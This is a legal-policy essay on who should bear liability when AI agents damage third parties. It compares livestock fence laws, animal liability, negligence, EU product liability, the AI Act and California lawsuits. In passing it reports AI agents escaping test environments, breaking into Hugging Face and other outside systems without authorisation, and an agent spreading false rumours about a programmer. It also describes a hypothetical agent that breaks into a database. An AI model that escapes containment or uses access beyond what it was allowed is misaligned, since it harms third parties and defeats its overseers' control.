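A liability rule for AI agents could also raise total welfare but leave some people worse off. Suppose lawmakers made deployers pay for all the harm their agents do to third parties. A large company could buy insurance and improve its containment. A two-person business whose agent collects prices from public websites might have to shut the agent down, even if the agent had never harmed anyone. Under the opposite rule, every small website owner would have to pay for defences or bear the damage.

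People who expect to lose from a new rule can block it, as they did in most Georgia counties before 1881. Lawmakers who want to change who pays for damage should therefore decide on compensation when they write the law, because the winners are unlikely to organise it afterwards. Compensation can take forms other than cash. Some Georgia tenants needed a pasture to replace the open range, and a small deployer might need free testing tools or a website's permission to use a supervised entrance for agents.

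Among those who lose free access, people who relied on it and have few alternatives have the strongest claim. A large developer that had saved money by leaving third parties to bear the damage would have a much weaker one.

### Local option when agents cross borders

Local option was workable for livestock because most farms were too far from any boundary for cattle to wander across it. Boundaries still caused trouble, as in the Georgia case *Hackney v. Leake*. The Blooming Grove district adopted the stock law in May 1891, but the neighbouring Esom Hill district never did. That October, at the request of the plaintiffs and others, county commissioners moved some land from Esom Hill to Blooming Grove. Hackney had lived more than a mile from the boundary and now lived on it, next to land whose fences could not keep his stock out. The defendants argued that the stock law could take effect on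 the transferred land only by a vote of the people affected.

Distance gives no such protection from AI agents. An agent that a Texas company runs from a data centre in Virginia can corrupt a shop's records in Vermont as easily as those of a shop across the street, so every state is exposed to agents run from any other.

How much this matters depends on the kind of rule. Local option suits rules about compensation better than rules about how developers must build or test their models. A state could make deployers pay for harm that their agents do to people within its borders. A court would need to know where the victim was, much as a Kansas court needed to know in which county a steer had eaten the corn. Rules about building and testing are harder to confine to one state. If a developer releases the same model everywhere, the strictest state's requirements may in practice apply to people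 in states that chose looser rules.

The United States is now arguing about how much of this choice to leave to the states. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025) reports that House Republican leaders considered a second attempt at a moratorium on state AI laws in November 2025, after the first had failed in Congress. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

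In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to override state law. Colorado had already replaced its act with a weaker one in May, before any court ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI.

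The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Their June draft would have suspended state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The version they introduced in July is narrower. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) explains that states could not impose new duties on developers for transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting related to catastrophic risks from the most powerful models. States could still regulate deployers and users, and their generally applicable laws, probably including ordinary tort law, would stand.

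This division roughly matches the distinction between containment and compensation. Congress would set safety duties for the developers of models that people use everywhere, and states would keep most of the law on who pays for harm. The bill also defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. States would still handle smaller losses, which are more like a farmer's loss of corn to stray livestock.

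On 19 November Trahan went further and called for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would stay in force. A floor would preserve more local choice, but strict states would still affect what developers release elsewhere. Courts or officials would also have to decide which laws count as more protective. That was easy with fence laws, because a county's livestock owners either had to restrain their animals or did not. Comparing a state law that requires more audits with a federal one that requires faster incident reports would be harder.

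Georgia's history is also a reason to ask who benefits when a decision moves to another level of government. Supporters of the stock law lost most of the early county votes, then got the law through smaller districts and the legislature. Companies and campaigners in the AI dispute also have reason to favour whichever level they expect to win at. If Congress cancelled stricter state AI laws, it would overrule local choices, as Georgia's legislature did. But the effect on liability could be the opposite, because Congress would remove duties from developers, whereas Georgia's legislature imposed one on livestock owners.

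Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, with 256 seats in the House and 55 in the Senate (WilmerHale, *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). Both numbers are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto. Londono (2026) warns in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy* that any new AI law will have to survive a veto. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, think the election could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

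## Legal arguments that treat AI agents like animals

Congress or the states will have to choose a liability rule for AI agents, and several scholars have looked for one in animal law. Judges have borrowed from animal law before, as when an English court in 1866 extended the rule on straying cattle to escaping water.

### From cattle to reservoirs

John Rylands hired an engineer and contractors to build a reservoir for his mill in Lancashire. They found old mine shafts under the site and failed to seal them properly. In December 1860 the water burst through the shafts and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. Rylands himself had not been careless, so it was unclear why he should pay for the damage.

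In *Fletcher v Rylands* (1866), Justice Blackburn drew a general principle from cases in which the law was already settled, such as a man having to pay if his cattle ate his neighbour's corn or if filth from his privy leaked into the cellar next door. Under that principle, anyone who brings something onto his land for his own purposes, knowing that it is likely to do mischief if it escapes, must keep it in "at his peril". If it gets out, he must pay for the natural consequences, however careful he was. Blackburn allowed an excuse if the escape was the victim's own fault, and perhaps if it was an act of God.

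An AI agent fits this description quite well. A company runs it for its own purposes, and it does strangers no harm until it gets into their systems. But judges have narrowed the principle a great deal since 1866:

- When the House of Lords upheld the decision in 1868, Lord Cairns limited it to "non-natural" uses of land.
- In *Read v Lyons* (1947), an inspector hurt by an explosion inside a munitions factory recovered nothing, because nothing had escaped from the premises.
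- The *Cambridge Water* case (1994) added that the defendant must have been able to foresee the type of damage.
- In *Transco v Stockport* (2003), the Lords kept the rule only for exceptionally dangerous and unusual uses of land.

Australia's highest court went further in 1994 and absorbed the rule into negligence.

American judges disagreed about *Rylands* from the start. In *Turner v. Big Lake Oil* (1936), the Texas Supreme Court refused to apply it to salt water that escaped from an oil company's ponds. The judges reasoned that storing water is unusual in England, where it rains so much, but necessary in much of Texas. Colorado's judges had rejected the English cattle rule for similar reasons in *Morris v. Fraker*.

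Most states now apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of case law that many judges follow, limits the term to uncommon activities that carry a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

A hypothetical case helps to compare this rule with the alternatives. A small retailer asks an AI agent to collect competitors' prices, which is lawful. One company deploys the agent, and another developed the model it uses. The agent breaks into a wholesaler's private database, copies the price list and corrupts the order records, which cost $40,000 to restore. Nobody told it to break in, and nobody knew of a similar agent having done so.

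The wholesaler would probably lose under *Rylands* as it now stands, because nobody suffered physical harm and businesses increasingly use agents for ordinary work. Shavell's argument against requiring that an activity be uncommon would help the wholesaler, but courts have not adopted it.

### Wild animals, dangerous pets and straying cattle

Under the common law's separate rules for animals, the keeper of a wild animal is strictly liable for injuries it causes, even if that animal was gentle. In *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus* (1957), a small dog frightened a trained elephant, which knocked over a booth and injured a woman inside. Justice Devlin accepted that this elephant was no more dangerous than a cow, but held the circus liable because elephants as a species are dangerous.

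The owner of a domestic animal, such as a dog, is strictly liable only if he knew that the animal was unusually dangerous. Otherwise the victim must prove negligence. People call this the "one free bite" rule, although an owner can learn that a dog is dangerous before it bites anyone. Many American states have replaced the rule with statutes that also cover the first bite.

Straying livestock are different again. Under a fence-in rule, the owner pays for eaten crops even if the cow is placid and has never strayed before. If courts extended each rule to AI agents, the wholesaler's claim would depend on which one they chose:

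| Rule | What the victim must show | Result for the wholesaler |
|---|---|---|
| Wild animal | The animal belongs to a dangerous kind | Wins if the court classes such agents as dangerous |
| Domestic animal | The keeper knew this one was dangerous | Loses unless it can prove negligence |
| Straying livestock, fence-in | The animal came onto the land and did damage | Wins |

The agent in this case behaved more like a stray cow than a vicious dog, because it went somewhere without permission and damaged property there. But recent proposals to treat AI agents like animals have mostly borrowed from liability rules for animal bites.

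### Robots as animals before AI agents

The comparison is older than today's AI agents. In *Frankenstein Unbound* (1981), the political scientist Sam Lehman-Wilzig considered dangerous animals as one legal model for intelligent machines, along with products, slaves, children and human agents. Schaerer, Kelley and Nicolescu proposed domesticated animals as a model for robots in *Robots as Animals* (2009).

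Civil-law countries, whose private law rests mainly on written codes, already have statutes that could serve as a pattern for AI liability. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) notes that several of them hold keepers of animals and motor vehicles liable without fault. The French civil code makes an animal's owner or user responsible for harm it causes, even after it has strayed or escaped. The German code also covers animal keepers, but those who keep domestic animals for their livelihood can avoid liability by showing that they took proper care.

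*The AI Liability Puzzle* also warns that strict liability still assumes that the person who pays created a danger and could control it. This is a problem for any rule that treats an agent's user like an animal's owner. The retailer chose the agent's task but could not retrain the model or inspect it. The deployer had more control because it could limit which systems the agent reached.

### Pomeranians, pit bulls, foxes and wolves

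Jordi Weinstock, a lecturer at Harvard Law School, has developed a way to sort AI agents with his colleagues Jonathan Zittrain and Josh Joseph. They grade an agent by how dangerous it is and by how "domesticated" it is, meaning how far a responsible person controls it. In an interview for the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf*, Weinstock gave an example of each type:

| Type | Danger | Clear owner? | Example |
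|---|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | Low | Yes | An Air Canada chatbot offered a discount that the airline did not want to honour |
| Pit bull | High | Yes | A military AI system |
| Fox | Low | No | An agent spread false rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code |
| Wolf | High | No | An agent empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet |

The wholesaler's case is like one involving a Pomeranian or a pit bull because the agent has a known user and deployer, so the wholesaler has someone to sue. A court would still have to decide which company counts as the owner, and whether that owner is liable only for negligence or strictly liable, meaning it must pay even if it was careful.

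The scheme is more useful for agents that nobody seems to own. Weinstock describes thousands of agents giving each other tasks until no one can trace the last one to a person. He also describes agents that users started and then forgot about, and compares them to stray dogs. He suggests that lawmakers consider something like incorporation for such agents, so that victims could sue the agents themselves. This would help a victim only if the agent had money or insurance.

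Animal law draws the line differently, because it treats a wolf in a zoo as a wild animal even though it has a keeper, who must pay if it bites someone. Weinstock's wolf is troublesome because no keeper can be found, and a stricter rule for keepers would not solve that.

Weinstock also admires England's Charter of the Forest, which he dates to the twelfth century, though Henry III's government issued it in 1217. The charter regulated an existing practice in the royal forests, where owners had to cut three claws from a dog's forefoot so it could not chase the king's deer. Owners who failed to do so paid three shillings whether or not the dog had hurt a deer, so the rule served to contain dogs rather than to compensate for harm. A modern version might fine a company for giving an AI agent more access than its task required.

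### Adapting the Animals Act

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026), a paper mainly about British criminal law, contains a more specific proposal. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to make lots of money, and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme. Perhaps nobody is guilty, because the user did not intend a crime and the developer did not foresee one. One remedy Krook considers is a new law modelled on the United Kingdom's Animals Act 1971, with the user as the agent's "keeper".

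In Krook's version, the user would be strictly liable for an agent known to be dangerous, such as one with a record of criminal behaviour or no safeguards. Krook acknowledges that if agents misbehave rarely and at random, the user may have no way of knowing that a particular agent is dangerous. The retailer would escape liability for this reason.

But the difficulty comes partly from how Krook reads the Act, which has separate provisions for different animals. The keeper of an animal from a dangerous species is liable even without knowing that the particular animal is dangerous. Knowledge matters only for animals of other species. Section 4 makes the person in possession of straying livestock liable for damage to a neighbour's land and property, regardless of what that person knew. A law based on section 4 would give the wholesaler a claim that it lacks under Krook's version.

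Under the Act, someone who loses possession of an animal remains its keeper until another person takes over. A similar rule for AI would make the last person in charge of a forgotten agent responsible for it, provided that a victim could trace that person.

Naming the user as keeper is harder to defend, because a person who types a request usually knows less about an agent's weaknesses than the company that deploys it. An animal can have more than one keeper under the Act, so a law for AI agents could make the deployer a keeper as well.

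### Strict liability or negligence

Some scholars argue for strict liability for AI without relying on the comparison to animals. Matthew Scherer would ordinarily apply it to AI systems that a specialised agency had not certified as safe. *Just Strict Liability* makes the moral argument that people owe each other care, and that someone who hands that job to a machine that cannot perceive or judge a situation as a human would has let others down, even if the decision was reasonable. The retailer could have given the task to an employee, who would probably have known not to break into a database. On this view, the retailer should be liable because it used an agent instead.

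Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* defends negligence as the main basis for developers' liability, partly because AI models bring large benefits to people who never pay the developer. If developers must pay for all the harm but collect only part of the benefit, they may withhold abilities that would do more good than harm. For instance, a model that is good at finding security flaws could help the wholesaler protect its database as well as help an agent break into it.

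Another reason is that the duty to take reasonable care, which negligence law imposes, applies in many situations. Products liability, the special law on defective goods, mostly concerns things that a company sells or distributes. Negligence can also cover a developer that runs a model internally, as OpenAI did in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, or one that lets thieves steal a model, while products liability may not.

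However, Ramakrishnan finds a serious gap in current negligence law, which requires people to avoid causing purely economic loss only in narrow circumstances. If a carelessly built AI sales agent defrauds a customer, the customer may have no claim against anyone. The wholesaler could face the same problem if a court treated its $40,000 loss as purely economic rather than as property damage.

Ramakrishnan would fill the gap by requiring developers to take care not to release agents that commit acts that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them, such as breaking into a private database. He would also let a plaintiff go to a jury based on the malfunction alone, without paying experts to show what the developer did wrong. With both reforms, the wholesaler would have a realistic claim, though it could still lose if the developer persuaded the jury that its testing and safeguards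 had been reasonable.

This is the main practical difference from the straying-cattle rule, which makes owners liable however careful they are. As Shavell showed, a negligence rule also gives a careful company no reason to consider how many agents it runs. Ramakrishnan's point about benefits only partly answers that objection, because some agents provide little benefit to anyone except their users.

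Ramakrishnan worries that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating the risks of their own models and disclosing what they find. He therefore wants regulators or independent experts to check models in advance. A rule like the one for dangerous dogs could make the problem worse, since a developer that never looked for dangerous behaviour could truthfully say that it did not know of any. The rule for wild animals avoids this because it applies regardless of what the keeper knew about the individual animal.

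Herbosch also favours keeping the existing law, but uses products liability as well as negligence. He rejects the common assumption that AI is too unpredictable for ordinary tort law. Courts have found ways to deal with uncertainty in medical cases, where patients often cannot be sure whether better treatment would have saved them. He also proposes treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, for which American law generally holds the maker strictly liable. The wholesaler might then argue that the developer had trained the model on too few examples of respecting access limits. It would first have to convince a court that the model was a product, and then prove what was missing from a huge dataset that only the developer could see.

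Henderson (2026) makes the broadest attack on strict liability in *Rethinking Robot Liability*. He argues that a single strict rule for all AI makes no sense, because an AI-enabled treadmill is much less dangerous than an AI demolition robot. He thinks negligence and products liability will work better than critics expect, with special legislation for potentially catastrophic activities. He also argues that no theory of tort law can justify one system for AI and another for everything else.

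Henderson's first objection is a good argument against a blanket rule, but it does not apply to animal law, which treats an elephant differently from a spaniel. His last objection is less convincing, because the law already treats similar losses differently according to their source. A farmer in a fence-in state must pay if his cow tramples a neighbour's corn, however careful he was, but usually pays only for carelessness if his truck rolls into the same field. Lawmakers made that distinction because cattle were so likely to wander, and they could make another for AI agents if the evidence supported it.

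Henderson expects insurance to cover most losses that tort law leaves uncompensated. If the wholesaler buys that insurance, it pays for its own protection, much as a farmer on the open range did.

### Employers and agents

Other scholars start from the law on people who act for someone else. *AI Entities as AI Agents* (Lior, 2020) draws on *respondeat superior*, another form of strict liability. Under this doctrine, an employer must pay for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was not careless.

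In the wholesaler's case, the retailer or the deployer would take the employer's place. An employer can avoid liability if the employee was acting entirely for his own purposes. The agent broke in to find prices the retailer had asked for, so this defence would probably fail. If it had broken in to mine cryptocurrency, the defence would be stronger, although the wholesaler's loss might be the same. The cattle rule does not require a court to decide whether the animal was acting for its owner.

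Employer liability also requires that the employee did something legally wrong. This requirement is harder to apply to software than to a human burglar, because the law does not treat software as capable of intent or carelessness. Ramakrishnan considers this approach conceptually difficult for AI models, which is partly why he puts the duty on the developer instead.

Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2026) looks more widely at agency law and at principal-agent theory, the economics of what goes wrong when one person delegates work to another. An earlier version (2025) suggests that agency law could help decide when the companies that design, deploy and supervise agents should be liable. But Kolt doubts that a foreseeability test suits systems whose behaviour is so hard to predict. Under such a test, the developer and deployer could say that nobody had ever seen an agent act as theirs did.

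Kolt also considers a rule that human agents with special skills must meet a higher standard of care. If courts applied it to AI, a specialised purchasing agent would have to be more careful than a general-purpose one doing the same job. Large developers might then stop making specialised agents and leave them to smaller companies with fewer resources, whose agents could be less safe.

Agency law helps most in disputes among the retailer, the deployer and the developer, and is less helpful for the wholesaler, which had no dealings with any of them.

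### Fence rules for drifting pollen

People have already applied the choice between fence-in and fence-out rules to another new technology, genetically modified (GM) crops. Pollen from GM crops can drift onto a neighbour's farm and fertilise ordinary plants, and an organic farmer may then be unable to sell the crop as organic.

In 2004, voters in Mendocino County, California, banned genetically modified (GM) crops and animals. Soon afterward, the agricultural economist Daryll Ray compared the dispute over GM crops with the old disputes over livestock in *GMO crops* (2004). He saw two groups with roughly equal claims arguing over who should provide the fence. Ray recalled that American townships had adopted fence-in rules once crop farmers outnumbered livestock owners, but he did not take a side in the GM dispute.

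William Kerr, a professor at the University of Saskatchewan, told a Canadian parliamentary committee in February 2011 that where he grew up in British Columbia, people who did not want cattle in their vegetables had to fence them out (transcript on openparliament.ca). He suggested that farmers who wanted to avoid GM pollen should perhaps have to keep it out themselves, and noted that organic farming was the smaller industry.

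*Containing the GMO Genie* argues for a rule much closer to fence-in. It describes GM canola as the next generation of livestock and would use the tort of cattle trespass to hold biotechnology companies liable when plants they created and patented escape. The AI equivalent would be to hold the developer liable rather than the user or deployer.

Drew Kershen, a law professor at the University of Oklahoma, concluded that an organic farmer has no right to fields free of GM pollen. As Reason reported, he pointed out that organic certification depends on how farmers grow a crop, so a farmer who follows the rules can stay certified despite some accidental contamination. If he is right, part of the farmer's loss from contamination comes from buyers whose demands are stricter than the certification rules.

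Others have rejected a fixed answer. Heald and Smith (2006), in *The Problem of Social Cost in a Genetically Modified Age*, apply Coase's reasoning and conclude that courts should weigh each case separately. Endres and Schlessinger (2014), in *Pollen Drift*, use data on the costs and returns of GM and conventional farming. They recommend a negligence rule that considers what each side can do cheaply, so that both share the burden.

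A court in Western Australia decided such a case in 2014. Steve Marsh had lost organic certification for most of his farm after GM canola blew over from the land of his neighbour, Michael Baxter. Marsh sued for negligence and nuisance and lost, and an appeal court upheld the result two to one the next year. Marsh bore the loss, as he would have under a general fence-out rule, although the judges did not adopt one.

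No published work appears to apply the fence-in or fence-out choice to AI agents in any detail. Weinstock comes closest, suggesting that a bank's website could refuse any agent without the equivalent of a dog collar identifying its owner. This would fence agents out, but he does not say whether a bank that let in agents without collars should lose its right to compensation.

### What the victim should have done

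Most of the arguments about AI focus on the companies behind the agent. The fence comparison also raises the questions of what the victim, here the wholesaler, should have done to protect its database and what should follow if it did not.

Under Britain's Animals Act, damage by livestock does not count as the victim's own fault merely because he could have prevented it by fencing. If Parliament adapted the Act for AI agents, it would have to decide whether the same rule should protect a victim who could have prevented the damage with a password.

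Ordinary negligence law already considers the victim's conduct. In most American states, a jury reduces the damages by the victim's share of the blame. Jurors make that judgement after the harm has happened, whereas a lawful-fence standard would tell the wholesaler beforehand what it had to do. Suppose that its password was weak and a jury would assign it a quarter of the blame, or alternatively that it had met a published security standard and was blameless. It would recover these amounts of its $40,000 loss:

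| Rule | Weak password | Met the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Fence-in | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Fence-out with a lawful-fence standard | $0 | $40,000 |
| Negligence, if the defendants were careless | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| Negligence, if the defendants were careful | $0 | $0 |

A fence-out rule would help some victims more than a negligence rule would, even though it sounds like the worst rule for them. Because a lawful fence restores strict liability, a wholesaler with good security would be better off than under negligence if the developer and deployer had been careful. If the developer and deployer had been careless, the wholesaler with a weak password would be worse off than under negligence.

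The economists Guerra, Parisi and Pi propose a similar mixture of negligence and strict liability for robot accidents in *Liability for robots I* and a companion paper, though they don't mention fences. Operators and victims would answer for their own carelessness, and the manufacturer would pay if nobody had been careless. The wholesaler would therefore recover in full from the developer if everyone had taken care. The main difference is that a court would decide whether the wholesaler's security had been reasonable, instead of checking it against a published standard. A small business would find a published standard easier to follow, but officials would have to update it far more often than California has updated its barbed-wire standard, because AI agents' ability to get through defences will change much faster than cattle's ability to get through fences.

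## Who must contain AI agents under present law

No legislature has adopted a general fence-in or fence-out rule for AI agents. Lawyers rely on older laws on defective products, negligence, unfair business practices and hacking, plus a few newer ones on AI. Some of these laws require a company to contain its agents and let the state punish it for failing, while others determine whether a victim gets any money. A fence-in rule for cattle compensated the farmer and also gave the rancher a reason to control the herd, since he had to pay for the corn it ate. Under present AI law, a regulator might fine the developer of the retailer's agent that corrupted the wholesaler's records, and the wholesaler might still receive nothing for its $40,000 loss.

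### Europe's product liability directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) is the nearest thing to a fence-in rule in current law. It makes manufacturers liable without fault and expressly includes software in its definition of a product. Lawyers disagreed about whether software counted under the 1985 directive that it replaces. The new directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* predicts that it will make compensation easier to get when defective commercial AI software causes harm.

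A fence-in law makes a cow's owner liable because the cow strayed, but the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive makes a software manufacturer liable only if the product was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. When courts decide whether a product was defective, they must consider, among other things, its ability to keep learning after release. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer whose design allows unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that results.

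The claimant must prove the defect but gets more help than in an ordinary lawsuit. A court can order the manufacturer to hand over evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court must also presume a defect if an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage. An agent that breaks into a private database while collecting public prices would probably count as such a malfunction. A manufacturer can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the member state has removed that defence. Developers who have reported agents escaping from tests would find the defence hard to argue.

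Despite all this, the wholesaler would get nothing under the directive, because it is a company and only human beings can claim. They can recover for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that they do not use for work. The wholesaler's order records would not qualify anyway, because they are business data. A retired teacher could claim if the agent had wiped her family photographs.

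Companies must instead rely on each country's own law, which usually requires them to prove fault. The European Commission proposed a directive in 2022 that would have made such claims easier in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025. French law is in principle more favorable to claimants, because it makes the keeper of a thing liable without fault for damage the thing causes. However, it is unsettled whether software counts as a "thing" under this rule.

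The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If volunteers publish a model and a company builds a paid agent on it, the company is liable for defects in the agent, including those that came from the model, and the volunteers are not. A business that gives away a model to attract customers for its paid services would have a weaker claim to the exemption.

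A victim's poor security can reduce the award or eliminate it. The preamble gives the example of someone who negligently fails to install an update that would have prevented the damage. But the manufacturer cannot reduce its liability by showing that a third party also contributed to the damage, such as a hacker who exploited a weakness in the product. This is close to fence-in with a defence for careless victims, which worked well in Shavell's example of an accident that both sides could help prevent.

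### The AI Act and the planned investigations

The EU's AI Act deals with containment and gives victims no compensation. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation and inform the businesses that build on the model, though the duties are lighter for open-source models. Providers of the most powerful models must also reduce Europe-wide risks, report serious incidents, protect the models against theft, and test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations.

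These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. That October, its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen announced that its AI Office had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The requests concern the Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats them as the first test of the rules. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, says the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

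Formal proceedings could open in December or slip into January, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. On 6 December the Commission was still "currently assessing" OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

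*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Some argue that they are exempt under Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market or into service. OpenAI's agents were running on experimental models during an internal evaluation, so the exemption seems to fit.

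The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory. The agents reached the real internet by escaping, which is different. The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires providers of the most powerful models to address risks that may stem from their "development" as well as from their sale or use. The word "development" would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. The exemption would also be weaker for any model already on the market when its maker tested it.

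Timing is another possible defence for OpenAI. The Hugging Face break-in happened in July 2026, after the duties had begun but before the Commission could fine anyone for breaking them.

If the companies win on the research exemption, the Act would impose its lightest duties on models when they may have the fewest safeguards. Livestock law had no such gap, since a rancher in a fence-in county had to pay for damage his bull caused even if he never meant to sell the animal.

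### California's ban on blaming the machine

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. On that one point, they are in the same position as a rancher, who could not escape liability by arguing that the cow had wandered off by itself.

The statute does not make anyone strictly liable. Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was more to blame. In the wholesaler's case, the retailer, the deployer and the developer could each blame the other two. Yao (2026) observes in *Acting with AI* that neither AB 316 nor SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, settles how to divide responsibility among them.

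California's SB 53 is a containment law that requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use only internally, so the law expressly addresses internal use, which is in dispute in Europe. However, most break-ins by AI agents would fall far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe, which is almost the same as the one in the FRONTIER Act, the leading federal bill.

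### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's wider testing practices. He relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, which lets officials act against conduct that interferes with rights a community shares.

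The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It takes a fence-in position, arguing that people who use computers "should not be forced to take steps and bear the cost of protecting themselves" from unsafe experiments.

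Bonta also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents but had publicly disclosed only 27.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He also pointed to the reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. No judge had ruled on the claims by early December.

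Bonta wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, make it surrender profits and return improperly obtained money, and impose a penalty of $2,500 on each of the two defendants for every violation. The total penalty would depend on how the court counts violations, and would be about $3.5 million if each of the roughly 700 agents counted as one. The penalties would go to public funds, so even a complete victory would not necessarily compensate Hugging Face.

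The nuisance claim has some precedent in California. In 2017 a state appeals court upheld a public nuisance judgment against companies that promoted lead paint for home interiors while knowing it was dangerous. Bonta's emphasis on what OpenAI knew fits that case well. But the lead was still on the walls of identifiable houses, and Bonta has to show that OpenAI's testing is a continuing danger to computers that no agent has yet accessed.

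Advocacy groups are trying a similar route. In November the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which Public Citizen and two other groups joined, named Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as defendants. Unlike Bonta, private plaintiffs under this law must have lost money or property themselves. California's Supreme Court eased that requirement in 2023, when it let a doctors' association count staff time it had spent responding to an insurer's policy as such a loss. Private plaintiffs still cannot win damages under the law, so a third party that wants its losses repaid needs another kind of claim.

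### Negligence as the American default

That claim will usually be for negligence. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that American courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable under current law if the courts regard AI as socially useful. A victim would have to show that a company was careless in testing, releasing, monitoring or safeguarding its model.

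Carelessness is hard to prove while nobody agrees on what careful AI development involves. But a company can be negligent even if it follows common practice. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios that would have warned them of a storm, even though few tugs carried them. OpenAI's argument that every laboratory has the same problem would therefore not fully answer a negligence claim. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that a court can sometimes infer fault from the event itself, as when a self-driving car runs a red light. A jury might likewise infer fault when an agent breaks into a database.

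Plaintiffs often plead strict product liability as well. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI* (2026), a California complaint, combines both theories. So does Florida's June 2026 suit over ChatGPT, which adds public nuisance (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). American courts, however, have tended to classify standalone software as a service rather than a product, as Haykel (2025) explains in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*. That may be changing. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed over the design of Character.AI, a chatbot app.

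These suits concern people who used a chatbot or whom a user allegedly harmed, so they differ from a case in which an agent damages a stranger's computer, but OpenAI's defence in one of them would still apply. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company was responding to a claim that ChatGPT encouraged a mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. The argument that a harm was unforeseeable becomes weaker with every escape that developers disclose.

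### When the victim's security was poor

How much a victim's own carelessness costs depends heavily on the state. Suppose the wholesaler proves negligence, and a jury assigns it either 25 or 60 per cent of the blame because of its weak password. Of its $40,000 loss, it would recover:

| State | 25% to blame | 60% to blame |
|---|---|---|
| California | $30,000 | $16,000 |
| Texas | $30,000 | $0 |
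| Virginia | $0 | $0 |

California reduces damages in proportion to the victim's share of the fault. Texas does the same, but bars the claim if that share exceeds half. Virginia, Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and the District of Columbia keep the old rule that any contributing carelessness by the victim defeats a negligence claim. A Virginia wholesaler must therefore have taken reasonable care to protect itself before it can recover anything, much as a farmer on the open range must have a sound fence. The wholesaler is worse off in one respect, because it must also prove that the other side was careless.

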